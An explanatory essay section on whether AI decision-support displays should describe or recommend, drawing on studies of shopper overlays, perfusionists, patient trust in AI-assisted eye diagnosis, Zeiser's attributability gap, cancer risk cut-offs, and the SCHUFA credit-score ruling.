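People usually want to keep the final choice, but whether they also want a recommendation depends on the task. Patients trust a doctor's decision less when an AI has suggested the diagnosis, unless the doctor formed an opinion first. A descriptive display leaves more of the decision to the person, but it can still contain hidden value judgements, such as where to set the cut-off for a warning.

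### What users ask for

Dong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on AI-driven Visualisation Techniques on Decision Making*, showed eight postgraduate students a 360-degree video of a supermarket in a virtual-reality headset. Overlays on the video imitated what an AI might show a shopper through smart glasses, at four levels:

- **Inform** gave facts, such as where products were.
- **Nudge** steered the shopper gently, for example with flashing arrows and time estimates.
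- **Recommend** ranked a few options.
- **Instruct** picked one option and directed the shopper to it.

Inform is descriptive, Instruct is prescriptive, and the other two are in between. The students saw all four levels in each of six events and ranked the levels by preference. The table shows the average ranks, where 1 is best.

| Event | Inform | Nudge | Recommend | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
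| The shop has moved its aisles | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| A product is out of stock | 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Flash sale | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Comparing prices between sellers | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Fire drill | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| A phone call cuts the trip short | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

All eight students put Inform first when the aisles had moved and Recommend first when a product was out of stock. That makes sense, because a shopper who knows what they want only needs to find it, while one who needs a substitute has to compare products. Instruct didn't come first for any of the events.

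Surprisingly, Inform, which showed the exits, had the best average rank for the fire drill, although the researchers had designed Instruct for emergencies and two students said it would suit emergencies. The differences for the fire drill and the phone call weren't significant. The students were also watching a recording in a quiet room, so they were in no danger. The study was exploratory and measured only preferences, not how quickly or how well anyone decided.

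One student wondered whether advertising fees had influenced the AI's ranking. A shopper can't tell from the screen, and a purely descriptive display could have the same problem if it left out a cheaper seller.

Experts may want recommendations as long as they can ignore them. Perfusionists run the machine that does the work of a patient's heart and lungs during surgery. Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, consulted eight perfusionists through interviews and prototype tests. The perfusionists liked the idea of an AI as a "second pair of eyes" but didn't want to have to respond to its suggestions, partly because they might not have time.

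Four of them compared three ways of explaining a recommendation. They preferred a decision tree, which reaches the recommended action through a series of yes/no checks, to a table of probabilities or a description of what would have to change for another action to be right. One said the tree "allows me to construct my own decision making as well". They seem to have wanted advice they could retrace more than probabilities they had to interpret themselves.

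The perfusionists were unpaid volunteers, who may like AI more than their colleagues do. Clinical experts wrote all the recommendations by hand, and the study didn't test whether perfusionists would notice a bad one.

### What patients trust

The decision affects patients even though they don't see the display. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 489 and 570 members of the German public. Each participant imagined being the patient in four eye consultations, such as a glaucoma check or an emergency with a detached retina.

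In some versions, the doctor had no AI. In others, a descriptive AI highlighted features in images of the retina, or a diagnostic AI did the same and suggested a preliminary diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision. The diagnostic AI was only partly prescriptive, because it proposed an answer to one of the doctor's decisions, the diagnosis, but didn't recommend a treatment.

The second experiment also varied whether the doctor looked at the AI's output together with the images or made an independent assessment first. The table shows average trust in the medical decisions on a scale from 1 to 7.

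| AI support | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.28 | 5.17 |
| Descriptive, seen with the images | 5.37 | 5.51 |
| Descriptive, seen after the doctor's own assessment | – | 5.54 |
| Diagnostic, seen with the images | 5.00 | 4.87 |
| Diagnostic, seen after the doctor's own assessment | – | 5.35 |

When the doctor saw everything together, people trusted the decision significantly less with diagnostic than with descriptive support. The gap was 0.37 points in the first experiment and 0.64 in the second, or roughly 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations. People also found the doctor less trustworthy and less likely to consider their individual circumstances.

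When the doctor made an assessment first, the gap shrank to 0.19 points, which wasn't significant. Nearly all of this change came from higher trust in decisions with diagnostic support. In their written answers, many participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, and some asked for the AI to give an independent second opinion.

The type of support had a smaller effect on what people said they would do. In the first experiment, it made no significant difference to their willingness to follow the doctor's advice. In the second, willingness differed significantly, at 5.38 with diagnostic support and 5.89 with descriptive support when the doctor saw everything together. All four consultations ended with a worrying result, so many people may have wanted to follow the advice to be safe.

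The participants averaged about 25 years old and imagined the consultations, so older patients with real eye disease might respond differently. The descriptions also left out how accurate the AI was and whether it agreed with the doctor. The ratings therefore measure how people feel about a way of working, not whether their trust was deserved.

### Preferences and good decisions

The participants' worry about bias is reasonable, because wrong advice has often misled clinicians in other experiments. The evidence for their preferred remedy, answering before seeing the AI's advice, is weaker. In the experiment on medicines for aliens, answering first reduced over-reliance only under time pressure, and it took extra time that a busy clinic may not have.

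People can even perform better with a system they trust less. In the treasure hunt, explaining the expected results helped players more than showing the changed chances, but earned less trust. A designer who chose between these explanations by asking players which system they trusted more would have picked the less helpful one.

Preferences still matter, since a display can't help people who refuse to use it. People may also value making a choice for its own sake, even if someone else would choose slightly better. That is a good reason to let shoppers pick their own groceries, but a weaker reason to let a perfusionist ignore good advice, because the patient bears the consequences. A better reason to let perfusionists overrule the AI is that they may have information it lacks.

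### Whose decision is it?

One philosophical argument for descriptive displays doesn't depend on whether they improve results. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) distinguishes three questions about responsibility. Accountability is about who deserves blame or praise, answerability is about who can explain and justify the decision, and attributability is about whose values it expresses. The answers can differ, as when a manager takes the blame for an employee's choice.

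Zeiser's main example is Susan, a recruiter who wants a diverse team, values a good work ethic and is wary of workaholics. She uses an AI that ranks applicants and recommends the most promising, but she can't see how it weighs experience against education or other skills. If she follows its recommendation, the choice may reflect those hidden weights more than her own values.

Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, which occurs when a tool's values significantly influence a decision and the person making the decision hasn't endorsed those values. This can happen even if the AI describes every applicant correctly, because it could still rank them in a way that Susan would reject. Zeiser argues that even if the AI's weights happened to match Susan's, the decision wouldn't fully be hers unless she knew what those weights were.

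Zeiser considers three ways to close the gap:

1. Show people the tool's values so that they can endorse or reject them.
2. Let people adjust the tool to match their own values.
3. Have the tool supply only information, and leave the value judgements to the person.

The first can be difficult even with a good explanation. Zeiser describes a system that recommends breast cancer treatments by predicting what other doctors would choose. An explanation could show which facts about the patient most influenced the prediction, but not why those doctors thought the facts justified the treatment.

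One argument for descriptive displays is that they leave the decision to people. If an AI reports that a mole may be cancerous, the doctor and patient can remove it, watch it or leave it alone. The report is compatible with all three, so the choice seems to express their values rather than the software's.

Zeiser replies that descriptions contain value judgements too. Someone has to decide what to measure, which data to collect and which errors to tolerate. For example, an AI might describe applicants' personalities without recommending anyone, but its developers have already decided which traits are worth describing. How sure a person wants to be before accepting something as fact also reflects their character, and a careful doctor may rely on a tool built to a less careful standard.

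Zeiser acknowledges that people can't avoid relying on other people's judgements. A doctor who reads a medical study relies on choices the researchers made. Zeiser thinks machine learning can be worse because developers make many choices by intuition and don't document them. The difference seems to be one of degree, since human experts can't always explain their intuitions either, although a doctor can at least question a colleague.

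It is also unclear whether every decision should express the values of the person making it. Susan acts for a company, and applicants could reasonably object if their chances depended on which recruiter read their application. Zeiser does not specify which decisions need this kind of ownership. The argument for it seems strongest where people can reasonably disagree about what matters. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) points out that the reasons in a case don't always favour a single course of action. A patient choosing between a longer life and fewer side effects may face such a case, and an arrow would hide that there was a choice to make.

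### One patient, two cut-offs

A warning flag is a good test of Zeiser's reply. Suppose an AI estimates that a woman's ovarian tumour has a 20% chance of being cancer. One hospital's software flags patients with a risk of at least 10%, and another's uses a threshold of 30%, so only the first flags her. Neither screen is wrong about her, but the flag suggests that her doctor should act, while its absence suggests waiting.

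The difference comes from a judgement about which mistakes are worse. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) shows how to calculate a cut-off from that judgement. If the model's estimates are accurate, the best cut-off is h / (h + b), where h is the harm of intervening when a patient doesn't have the disease and b is the benefit of intervening when they do.

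A 10% cut-off is therefore right if the benefit of intervening is nine times the harm, and a 30% cut-off if it is about 2.3 times the harm. For the woman with a 20% risk, intervening is worthwhile if the benefit is more than four times the harm. A doctor who sees only the flag applies one of these ratios without knowing it.

Wynants and colleagues give results for a real model of ovarian cancer risk. Applied to 1,000 women of whom 410 have cancer, the same proportion as in their data, the results would be roughly as follows:

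| Cut-off | Cancers missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 8 | 230 |
| 10% | 12 | 177 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 |

Raising the cut-off from 10% to 31% would spare about 88 women a false alarm but miss 37 more cancers. Wynants and colleagues put the benefit of catching a cancer at 16 times the harm of a false alarm, based on estimated rates of death and serious complications. That ratio gives a cut-off of about 6%.

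The 31% cut-off makes the fewest mistakes in total, so a developer could easily choose it as the neutral, technical option. But minimising the total counts a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm, which few patients would accept. (The formula gives 50% for equal costs. The cut-off is lower here because, judging from the published figures, the model's estimates in that range were too low.)

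Cut-offs can also come from outside the clinic. *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis*, a study of emergency departments, used a cut-off that was constrained by policy and didn't account for the benefits and risks of treatment. It notes that the ideal cut-off probably varies between patients.

Zeiser's reply is therefore convincing for flags but less so for probabilities. If the screen shows "20%", the doctor and patient can decide for themselves how bad a missed cancer would be, although the number still depends on some of the developers' judgements, such as which tumours to count as cancer and which hospitals' data to use.

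Showing the probability isn't always practical. Wynants and colleagues favour it when there is time to discuss the options, but think risk groups linked to recommendations are more useful in emergencies. A flag can also be based on a stated trade-off that users can change, like the adjustable alerts some perfusionists asked for. A prescriptive display can also let users adjust its trade-offs. If Susan knew how the AI weighed applicants' qualities and had set the weights herself, its recommendation would reflect her values better than a personality profile whose assumptions she couldn't see.

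### When others treat a description as a decision

Designers can call a display descriptive, but they don't control how people use it. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts which patients in neurological intensive care will die in hospital. At the cut-off used in the external test, nearly 70% of the patients the model classified as high-risk survived. The paper calls the cut-off descriptive and warns against using it to limit treatment or withdraw life support, but a doctor who sees "high risk" on a screen may not have read that warning.

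Regulators have also had trouble classifying risk scores. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic or treatment output, so software that produced one failed a test for avoiding regulation as a medical device. The agency deleted that statement in 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

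A European case shows how a description can leave nobody responsible for explaining a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked what her score was based on. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

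The German court that heard her case saw a gap in this arrangement. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the decision because it hadn't made it, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU relied on the German court's account of how lenders used the scores in practice (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

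The ruling means that a company can't always avoid responsibility for a decision by supplying only a number. It concerns data protection, so it doesn't settle who is to blame when a doctor or pilot follows a bad display.
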